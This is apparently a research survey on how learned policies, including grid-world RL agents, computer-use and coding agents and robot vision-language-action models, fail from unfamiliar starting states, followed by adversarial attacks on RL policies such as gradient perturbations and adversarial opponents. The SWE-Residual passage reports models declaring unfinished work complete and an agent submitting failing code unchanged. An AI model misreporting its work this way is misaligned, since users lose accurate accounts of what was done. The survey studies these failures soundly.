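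For the test, Hamid and colleagues kept the layout and the instruction but moved the agent to another room. They ran the pretrained policy 100 times with extra randomness in its actions and noted which rooms it visited. They then picked ten random states in each of those rooms from which the task could still be solved. The table shows the success rate in per cent from the usual start and then from the new starts. REINFORCE is a simpler training algorithm than PPO, and the last column is the variant of PPO that they propose.

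| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Diversity-seeking PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 73.0 → 41.3 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 45.2 → 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.6 → 82.7 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 92.4 → 88.7 |

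PPO fine-tuning improved the pretrained policy's performance from the usual start in all five tasks, but worsened its performance from the new starts in four of them. In Four Rooms, the three fine-tuned policies perform almost identically from the usual start, but when the agent starts somewhere new, PPO succeeds 15% of the time and the other two succeed more than 80% of the time.

This is probably because fine-tuning narrowed the policy's behaviour. PPO makes successful actions more probable, so the policy comes to use a few routes that work from the usual start and stops using others that might have worked from elsewhere. A separate result supports this explanation. Given many attempts at the same BabyAI task, the PPO policy solved fewer of the 50 combinations than the pretrained policy did, although the PPO policy had trained on all of them.

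The diversity-seeking variant scores trajectories in groups of four, multiplying the group's average reward by a measure of how many of the four visited different sets of rooms. Four copies of the same successful route therefore score zero. This variant did best from the new starts in all five tasks.

This doesn't quite prove that diversity caused the improvement. To collect its groups, the variant runs extra episodes from intermediate states, so it also trained from more starts than PPO did. Part of its lead also comes from being better to begin with, since in Pickup it lost 30 points and PPO lost only 21. REINFORCE kept most of its success in Four Rooms without a diversity term. The comparison also slightly favours the pretrained policy, because the test uses only rooms it had visited.

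### Agents that operate computers

A computer-use agent built on a large language model is also a policy, and its initial state is the state of the machine, including the open windows, files and installed software. Benchmarks normally fix one initial state for each task. For example, according to *AgentHijack* (2026), OSWorld restores a saved snapshot of a virtual machine and then opens whatever the task needs.

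*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made 500 altered versions of 111 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications by running a short script before the agent began. Some scripts carry out the first steps of the task, and others open an unrelated tab or menu. If the menu the agent needs is already open, an agent that clicks it as planned will close it. Annotators checked by hand that each altered task was still solvable.

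The best agent was GPT-5.1 inside a framework that makes it check its plans and actions, without any additional training. It solved 68% of the original tasks and 41% of the altered ones. Human experts fell from 92% to 84%, so the altered tasks are somewhat harder, but not enough to explain the agent's drop. When the script had already done some of the work, the agent still solved only 52%. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained specifically to operate screens, fell from 23% to 10%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to training on tasks with a single start, though they did not test this by training a model on varied starts.

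Coding agents often start from someone else's work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of such a start unusually well. Three weaker models attempted programming tasks, and the study kept 198 cases in which the model reported that the work was complete but hidden tests still failed. Five stronger agents, used without further training, then received the original request and the machine or code as the first model had left it, with no hint that anything was wrong. The request, hidden tests and budget were the same as in a run from a clean start.

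On the code-repository tasks, success rates fell by 21 to 54 percentage points. GPT-6-Sol went from 66% to 34% and Gemini-3.8-Flash from 72% to 20%, although the median start already passed 98% of the hidden tests. Any agent that could do the task at all could have solved it by discarding the inherited changes and beginning again, but no agent did. In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash read the inherited code, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which it had passed from a clean start.

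Li and colleagues chose starts that look finished but are not, so their figures apply to a particularly misleading kind of start. Work that is merely half-finished seems to do less harm. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues switched between released models in the middle of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79% of the tasks alone and 72% when it took over the files of the weaker Haiku 4.5. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, success fell from 84% to 80%. When the stronger model also received the weaker model's full record of its work, success fell further, to 69% for the Claude pair and 68% for the GPT pair. The weaker models did better with a stronger model's half-finished files than alone, so an unfamiliar start can also help.

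Starting later also helped EvoCUA-32B, a computer-use model trained partly with reinforcement learning, in *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026). On tasks the model had failed, restarting it from a state shortly before its first mistake worked better than starting the whole task again, especially when it had only a few retries. The researchers also deliberately put agents into derailed states. The agents rarely recovered on their own, but recovered more than ten times as often with an explicit procedure for returning to an earlier state.

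*AndroidReality* (2026) reports losses of 13 to 36 points for eight mobile-phone agents, but these are harder to attribute to the starting state because some of its disturbances delay or drop the agent's actions during the task. Hamid and colleagues compared their grid-world policy before and after reinforcement learning, but none of these studies does this with a language model, so they don't show whether that training made the agents more dependent on familiar starts.

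### Average drops and the worst start

All of these experiments average over a sample of starts, which reveals little about the worst one. In the relay test, which is large for this kind of work, each agent took over from 39 other agents in 500 states apiece, or 19,500 states in total. If one such state in a million made the agent fall, and the states were independent, the test would have had about a 2% chance of including one. The real chance is lower because the five states taken from each run resemble one another.

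A sample also leaves out anything its source never produces, however large the sample is. The strangers' states come from their best runs, so none of them has the robot lying on the ground, a position from which Rajeswaran and colleagues' walker learned to get up. Zhao and colleagues' altered desktops contain only the changes that their annotators thought of.

Agents with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. An agent that fails 10% of the time might always fail from one start in ten, or it might fail one time in ten from every start. Only the first agent has specific bad starts that could be found and fixed. With a deterministic policy and simulator, one run from each start is enough to tell these cases apart. Language-model agents are less predictable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent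 may complete a task once and fail when it repeats the same task. When such an agent fails from a new start, repeated runs from both the old and new starts are needed to show that the new start caused the failure.

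## Experiments that move a robot's starting pose or scene

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text and add a part that outputs actions. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly compact VLA with 2.4 billion parameters. It receives up to four camera images at a time and predicts the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand over the next 30 steps.

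Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are not strictly reinforcement learning policies. A few receive reinforcement learning afterwards. Researchers can test both kinds in the same way as game agents. Errors compound in imitation learning, which is one reason to expect VLAs to perform poorly from unfamiliar starts.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

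LIBERO is a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. Researchers usually test on 40 of them. Each task comes with a file of stored initial states, so every policy faces the same few starts. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these states task by task. Many recent policies succeed in more than 95% of episodes.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made 10,030 altered versions of these tasks. Each changes one of seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's initial pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures or image quality. Only the pose and layout changes put the arm or the objects somewhere new. The researchers changed the pose by adding random offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 to the arm's joint angles (about 6 to 29 degrees, if the unit is radians). They changed the layout by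 either adding irrelevant objects or moving the object the robot has to handle.

The table shows success rates in per cent for the ten models tested. Nine learned by imitation alone, and the tenth, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT with reinforcement learning added.

| Model | Standard starts | Changed arm pose | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 74.2 |
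| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 38.7 | 69.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 6.0 | 68.9 |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 85.5 | 21.6 | 68.8 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 37.0 | 62.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 27.9 | 38.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 | 31.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 31.2 | 74.2 |

Fei and colleagues summarize their results as a drop in success rates from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of camera view and initial pose. $\pi_0$ fits that summary, succeeding 14% of the time with changed cameras and 6% with changed poses. The drops are slightly exaggerated because the researchers removed altered tasks that all or most models could solve. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from changed poses was 37% before the removal and 32% after it.

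Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to how well the policy handled changed starts. When the starting pose changes, RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT score within a point of each other, which is within the noise for 1,550 tasks with one attempt each. They tie when the layout changes. RIPT-VLA's extra training rewarded it for completing tasks. Those episodes probably began from LIBERO's standard starts, in which case the altered poses stayed just as unfamiliar. The extra training did not hurt performance, unlike the PPO fine-tuning that Hamid and colleagues tested in grid worlds.

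The layout scores combine tests that add extra objects with tests that move the target object. Several models, including $\pi_0$ and RIPT-VLA, did only slightly worse with extra objects but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually is instead of how to find it.

Training on other kinds of changes helped only a little when the robot's starting pose changed. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that varied the cameras, lighting, textures, instruction wording and image noise, and added extra objects, but did not vary the arm's starting pose. The success rate with changed poses rose from 22% to 30%, compared with a rise from 56% to 93% with changed cameras.

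### Newer models on changed starts

Newer models do much better from changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares several of them on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots. The table gives success rates in per cent. All the models in it learned by imitation, and Fast-WAM and ΔWAM also learned to predict future video.

| Model | LIBERO: standard | Pose | Layout | RoboTwin: standard | Pose | Layout |
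|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 27.6 | 56.8 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 34.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 44.5 | 60.7 | 91.2 | 53.2 | 83.2 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 92.2 | 81.4 | 91.3 |

ΔWAM's 96.2% success rate also shows that nearly all the altered poses are solvable, so the 2025 models' failures were mostly due to weaknesses in the models rather than impossible starting poses.

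But robustness on one benchmark is a poor predictor of robustness on the other. $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps most of its success from changed poses on LIBERO but loses about two thirds of it on RoboTwin. ΔWAM has the lowest layout score of the four on LIBERO and the highest on RoboTwin. Scores can also vary widely for the same model on the same benchmark. A rerun of $\pi_0$ succeeded from 41% of the altered poses, compared with 6% in the original test. ΔWAM's own figures need some caution too, because its stated overall rate on LIBERO-Plus is 87.8%, while its scores for the seven changes average about 83%.

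Several other recent models succeed well under 96% of the time from changed starting poses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 61% for a model that succeeds in 97% of standard episodes, *JevVLA* (2026) reports 66%, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 68%. Liang and colleagues report only an overall success rate, 94.6%, for CogACT2, an imitation-trained model. Its success rate from changed poses could be anywhere between about 65%, if all its failures came from those poses, and 100%.

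Reinforcement learning may help more when it trains a planner that directs the policy. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains such a planner and keeps the weights of the policy, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, fixed. Its lead over the best competing method was larger on changed robot poses than on any of the other six kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

The size of the change matters. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a range of initial arm poses on $\pi_{0.5}$ and on DeepThinkVLA, which was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. On average, the two models kept between 14% and 89% of their normal success, depending on the pose. A single success rate from changed poses is therefore an average over the offsets the testers chose.

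Xiao and colleagues then combined a changed pose with random noise in the robot's actions and tested 12 models. X-VLA kept 52% of its normal success and $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 43%, but none of the other ten kept more than 17%. The models trained partly with reinforcement learning (DeepThinkVLA, RIPT-VLA and SimpleVLA-RL) kept 8% to 13%. The test was deliberately harsh, because Xiao and colleagues picked settings that had hurt their two trial models or separated them most clearly. The noise also accounts for some of the loss.

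LIBERO-MOR can be a poor guide to how models handle changed starts, because it never changes the arm's starting pose. Chen and colleagues tested seven imitation-trained models against 22 disturbances, mostly corrupted images, instructions, sensor readings and commands. Overall success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Extra objects in the scene, the disturbance closest to a changed start, did the least damage, and the models kept 78% of their normal success. They kept 39% when the reported position of the robot's hand was wrong.

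### RoboRecover

The altered poses in LIBERO-Plus are random, but a working robot is more likely to end up in an awkward state through its own mistakes, such as dropping a bowl halfway to the plate. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,000 such states into starting points, 1,000 each in LIBERO and RoboTwin, and reserved 200 from each for testing.

All the RoboTwin states come from episodes in which a policy failed on its own. Most of the LIBERO states come from episodes in which the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions for the first 150 steps. Human operators produced some of the rarer kinds of states by steering the arm off course, then finished the task to show that it was still possible.

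Three annotators watched each recording and marked the step at which the episode had gone wrong but could still succeed. The simulator recreates that state by resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions up to the marked step. Li and colleagues kept a state only if the replay put the robot's hand and the objects within 2 mm of their original positions. The tested policy then takes over with the original instruction, no memory of the earlier steps, and a reset step limit. This resembles the relay test of Lan and colleagues, except that the policy takes over in the middle of a mistake instead of a good run.

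Li and colleagues also checked that the starts were solvable. Four policies tried each candidate start five times, and a start stayed in the set only if 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded.

All the tested policies learned from demonstrations. The table gives their success rates in per cent from each task's standard start and from the recreated states.

| Benchmark | Policy | Standard start | Recovery |
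|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | $\pi_0$ | 85.17 | 37.80 |
| LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.17 | 64.40 |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.67 | 46.80 |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.83 | 48.00 |
| LIBERO | Cosmos Policy | 97.83 | 52.10 |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.83 | 54.00 |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.33 | 49.83 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.33 | 43.20 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.67 | 33.03 |
| RoboTwin | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 34.50 | 32.60 |
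| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.00 | 49.33 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.75 | 59.50 |

On LIBERO, all six policies succeed at least 85% of the time from standard starts, but the best recovery rate is 64%. UnifoLM has the highest success rate from standard starts but only the fourth-highest recovery rate. Its recovery rate is 16 points below that of $\pi_{0.5}$, a difference well outside the margin of error, though many of the smaller differences are not. On RoboTwin, the gap between standard success and recovery is narrower for the weaker policies, whose lower success rates from standard starts left less room for a drop. Some of the recreated states also come late in the task, when part of it is already done.

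The size of the gap depends partly on how Li and colleagues selected the starts. They discarded states from which nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, so $\pi_{0.5}$'s chance of recovering from a typical mishap could be higher or lower than 64%.

Policies were particularly bad at recovering from their own mistakes. On RoboTwin, the policy that had produced a state recovered from it only 15–20% of the time, while the best other policy recovered 58–70% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the researchers took these states from episodes that the original policy had failed. Even so, one policy's failure from a state is weak evidence that no policy could recover from it. Choosing the most successful of the six policies for each start, after seeing the results, gives a success rate of 92% on LIBERO and 96% on RoboTwin. A real system couldn't choose this way,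 but the result shows that the policies fail from different starts.

The starts are not easy, however. A human operator who took over in 50 of the LIBERO scenarios completed 82% of them. $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate rose from 64% to 74% when it took over 30 steps earlier, before the mistake had fully developed. In a simulator, starting earlier only requires replaying fewer actions. A physical robot can retrace the path of its arm, but this doesn't restore objects it has knocked over.

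Recovery and robustness to preset changes also seem to be different abilities. Fast-WAM scores 52% overall on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 82% for Cosmos Policy, but is slightly better at recovery. A policy can apparently handle an unusual camera angle but fail to recover from a dropped bowl, or the reverse.

### Physical robots

Trials on physical robots are much smaller, and few involve reinforcement learning. An early exception is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot hand by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. Their procedure scrambles the cube with about 20 random moves before the hand starts. This varies the initial condition less than it seems to, because ordinary software works out the solution and the policy only has to turn the cube over and rotate its top face. A different scramble mostly gives the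 hand a different sequence of the same few movements.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) placed objects at random positions in front of a small robot arm, both when recording demonstrations and when testing. Three imitation-trained models, including $\pi_{0.5}$, performed almost perfectly on the combinations of movement and object they had practised. This shows that such models can handle varied starts when the demonstrations cover them. Tsagkas and colleagues also warn, citing earlier work, that rearranging the objects in a scene can make a trained vision-language-action model fail completely.

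ΔWAM tested three imitation-trained models on a physical arm that stacked bowls and inserted test tubes. It used two altered layouts per task and scored each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed. Of the 12 comparisons with the standard layout, nine showed a lower score and three showed no change. The ΔWAM model's score for inserting tubes fell from 1.00 to 0.83 on one altered layout and 0.67 on the other. The declines match the simulations in direction, but each score averages only three attempts, so the sizes of the drops are very uncertain.

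All of these trials took place in laboratories, so none isolates the initial condition as the cause of an accident involving a learned controller in everyday use. A record of an unusual start before a crash would not be enough to establish that cause. An investigator would need repeated runs from both that start and ordinary ones, as with computer-use agents.

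## Attack experiments on observations, opponents and initial conditions

Most of the experiments on altered poses and scenes chose the changes at random, so they measured average performance under those changes. An attacker looks for the change that reduces performance the most. Attack experiments can therefore show how badly a policy can fail, but not how often it would fail without an attacker.

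*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies. After training, an attacker can show the policy false observations, play against it, or rearrange the environment before an episode starts. These attacks require different levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients, a grey-box attacker can run the network on any input but can't read the weights, and a black-box attacker can only see which actions the policy takes.

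### False observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran the first attacks of this kind on trained policies. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). Each agent receives the last four frames of the game, at 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1. The attacker has white-box access, alters the frames throughout the game, and can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The change is

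$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the probabilities the policy gives to its actions. The loss $J$ is low when the policy is confident in the action it currently prefers. The attacker computes how $J$ responds to each pixel, then brightens the pixels that raise it and darkens the ones that lower it, all by $\epsilon$. This makes the preferred action less likely, which does harm if that action was a good one.

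Tiny changes can work because the input has 28,224 pixel values and the attacker changes each one so that they all shift the loss in the same direction. If every pixel had the same influence on the loss, the attack would shift the loss about 168 times as far as random changes of the same size, whose effects mostly cancel out.

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the attack often cut an agent's score by half or more. A change of this size is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so it disappears if the image is saved in an 8-bit format. An attacker would have to alter the numbers just before they reach the network. Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong it added a fake ball below the real one.

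Attackers without access to a policy's weights can train their own policy on the same game and use it to compute the changes to the observations. Huang and colleagues found this less effective than using the target policy's weights, but it still lowered scores considerably in most games.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized these attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all sensor readings within $\epsilon$ of the true ones. The policy chooses an action based on $\hat s$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car with a false GPS position may steer correctly for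 its reported position and hit a wall.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The false state appears only in $\pi(a|\hat s)$. The transition probabilities $p$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state. Since $\tilde V(s')$ is on the right-hand side, the strongest adversary considers both the immediate harm from the action it provokes and the harm it can do later.

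Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary can alter a policy's observations, there may be no policy that is best from every state, although an ordinary Markov decision process always has one. In their three-state example, the adversary always shows the policy the wrong state. The normally optimal policy then receives no reward, while a random policy still receives some because its actions don't depend on its observations.

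They also prove that the loss in value is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\;\max_{s,\;\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the false state shifts the action probabilities, from 0 to 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound therefore only becomes useful when $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is below about 0.01. It does suggest a defence, which is to penalise the policy in training if its actions change much within $B(s)$.

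Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO policies for three simulated robots. The table gives the mean reward over 50 episodes for undefended policies, with normalised sensor readings. The critic attack uses the value estimates from the policy's own training.

| Robot | Limit $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 |
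| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 |

The walker appears almost perfectly robust under random noise and the critic attack, but a stronger attack reduced its return to 914. This attack first runs the fixed policy to learn how much return follows each action in each state. It then searches for the false observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated return. Surviving a weak attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and a search over initial conditions that finds no failures may also have been too weak to find them.

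With the penalty on action changes, the humanoid earned a reward of 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. Simply training under attack worked badly. A hopper that spent half its training under attack earned only 174, even without an attack.

### Observation attacks and defences since 2020

Attacks have also improved. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. It also describes a 2024 attack that coordinates its perturbations over time and further degraded the performance of agents trained to be robust.

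They also dispute how much it matters that a best robust policy may not exist, arguing that the problem affects only a few exceptional states in complex tasks. In all other states, the best action is the same for the true state and the false one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy. On this view, a policy can be robust without performing worse under normal conditions. Trained networks still fail because training keeps their average error small, whereas robustness requires their largest error to be small.

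The argument depends on the adversary's limit, $\epsilon$. It assumes that false readings never turn "brake" into "keep going", but an adversary with a larger $\epsilon$ can cause more of these errors.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences. The agents were trained with DQN, PPO or SAC to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a highway. The attacks used the policy's gradients, with five limits on perturbation size from 0 to 0.05. Each combination's score summarises its return across those limits, and a score of 1 means no loss compared with the undefended agent in normal conditions.

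The worst undefended result on the lander was 0.59, for SAC. On the highway, no undefended agent lost more than about 3%. These attacks are fairly basic, though, and the walker's results show that basic attacks can be misleading. The highway PPO agent also scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which suggests that its actions hardly depend on its observations.

The defences in this benchmark clean up observations before they reach the policy, without retraining it. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score on the lander from 0.59 to 0.75. But the same smoothing cut the highway SAC agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.54, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. A detector that replaces suspicious observations did far more harm than the attacks, lowering the lander DQN agent's score to about −2.0. None of these defences is safe to add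 to a policy until it has been tested in normal conditions.

Attacks spread over time also work on controllers built to withstand disturbances. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked learned controllers for four-legged walking robots with sequences of low-magnitude perturbations, and even state-of-the-art robust controllers failed significantly. Random testing is unlikely to find such a sequence because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

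### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An attacker who can't tamper with a policy's sensors may still control something the policy observes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in games between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and another humanoid, the blocker, tries to stop it. The attacker controls the blocker at every step and can make it move in any way its body allows. The attacker has only black-box access to the runner's policy, but can play against a frozen copy of it as often as it likes.

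Freezing the runner, or "victim", turns the attack into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_v$ the victim's, the attacker faces an environment with transitions

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot|s)$$

where the victim's fixed policy $\pi_v$ is just another part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training.

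"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" trains a blocker against a fixed runner policy in a simulated game where the runner tries to cross a finish line. The trained blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact. This blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

To test whether seeing the blocker was responsible, the researchers held constant the part of the runner's observation that gives the blocker's position. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%, so the information that the adversary exploits helps the runner in ordinary play.

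Training the runner further against this adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the old one had. The new adversary lies flat and trips the runner.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. Four-legged "ant" wrestlers were harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, 15 instead of 24. The ant's stability could also explain the difference, since the ant rarely fell in the relay test either.

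An attack can succeed even when the victim observes far fewer numbers and the agents never touch. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022), a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes little more than the positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart. The human's position is irrelevant to the task, but Lim and Soh trained simulated humans that could stop the robot by loitering near a corner. In one run, the robot froze on its way to the second box and stayed there until the episode ended. Some of these simulated humans also disrupted robots they had never trained against.

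### The attack on KataGo

These victims were far from perfect, so their weaknesses may reflect limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

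The attacker has grey-box access and can affect the game only by playing legal moves. It trains against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weaker ones. It searches ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then patched KataGo against this trick and built a new adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched version with ten million search steps per move. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

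*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that KataGo was still vulnerable to ring attacks. A new adversary beat the May 2024 network, whose training had included ring positions, in 56% of games at 65,536 search steps per move. A Go program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

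### Three items in a kitchen

Go also shows how hard it is to define a fair change to a position. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which another team added two chosen moves to a Go board, which made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 search steps. They call the altered position unrealistic because the move history given to KataGo includes a seemingly poor move that it supposedly just chose. They add that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could make the opponent resign.

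Wang and Liu avoid this problem in Overcooked by allowing only changes that could arise in normal play. Two cooks put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it, and a single policy controls both of them. The attacker acts once, before the first move, and can make up to three changes. Each one puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter within the cooks' reach, or puts onions in an empty pot. The objective is

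$$\min_{\hat s_0^e}\ \rho(\pi,s_0^a,\hat s_0^e)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{D}(s_0^e,\hat s_0^e)\le 3$$

where $s_0^a$ is the starting state of the cooks, $s_0^e$ the normal kitchen and $\hat s_0^e$ the altered one. The expected reward is $\rho$, and $\mathbb{D}$ counts the changes.

Solving this exactly would mean playing many games in every possible kitchen. With 20 free counters, there are already 9,120 ways to put three onions or dishes on different counters. Wang and Liu therefore record games in the normal kitchen and estimate how much each change would reduce the probability of the policy's usual actions. Their first-order approximation is

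$$J(\hat s_0^e)=\sum_t g_t\cdot\big(s_0^e-\hat s_0^e\big)$$

where the gradient $g_t$ gives the effect of each feature of the kitchen on the probability of the policy's preferred action at step $t$. Multiplying it by the change and adding up over all recorded steps predicts the total drop in probability. Each item affects its own part of the observation, so the attacker can score the changes one at a time and combine those with the highest scores. Before doing so, the attacker discards any change that was common in the recorded games.

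The attack uses the same kind of gradient information that Huang and colleagues used, but the attacker can only apply it to real objects. The attack needs white-box access, though kitchens chosen to disrupt one agent also disrupted other agents more than random kitchens did.

The approximation is crude. It assumes that an item stays where the attacker put it for the whole game. It also relies on gradients, which describe very small changes, even though an onion is either present or absent. And $J$ doesn't measure reward, so a kitchen could score highly because the cooks would make soup in a different but equally good way.

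The attack still works. The table gives mean scores in six kitchen layouts for undefended agents that had extra training in normal kitchens. Self-play agents learned only with themselves, while co-play agents first trained with a varied group of partners.

| Layout | Self-play: normal | Random items | Chosen items | Co-play: normal | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 | 365.6 | 234.7 | 121.3 |
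| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 399.2 | 75.8 | 19.4 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 327.6 | 44.5 | 37.7 |
| Double Counters | 304.7 | 29.8 | 9.3 | 324.4 | 37.8 | 6.6 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 307.6 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Clear Div. | 549.5 | 23.5 | 4.9 | 631.0 | 45.6 | 5.1 |

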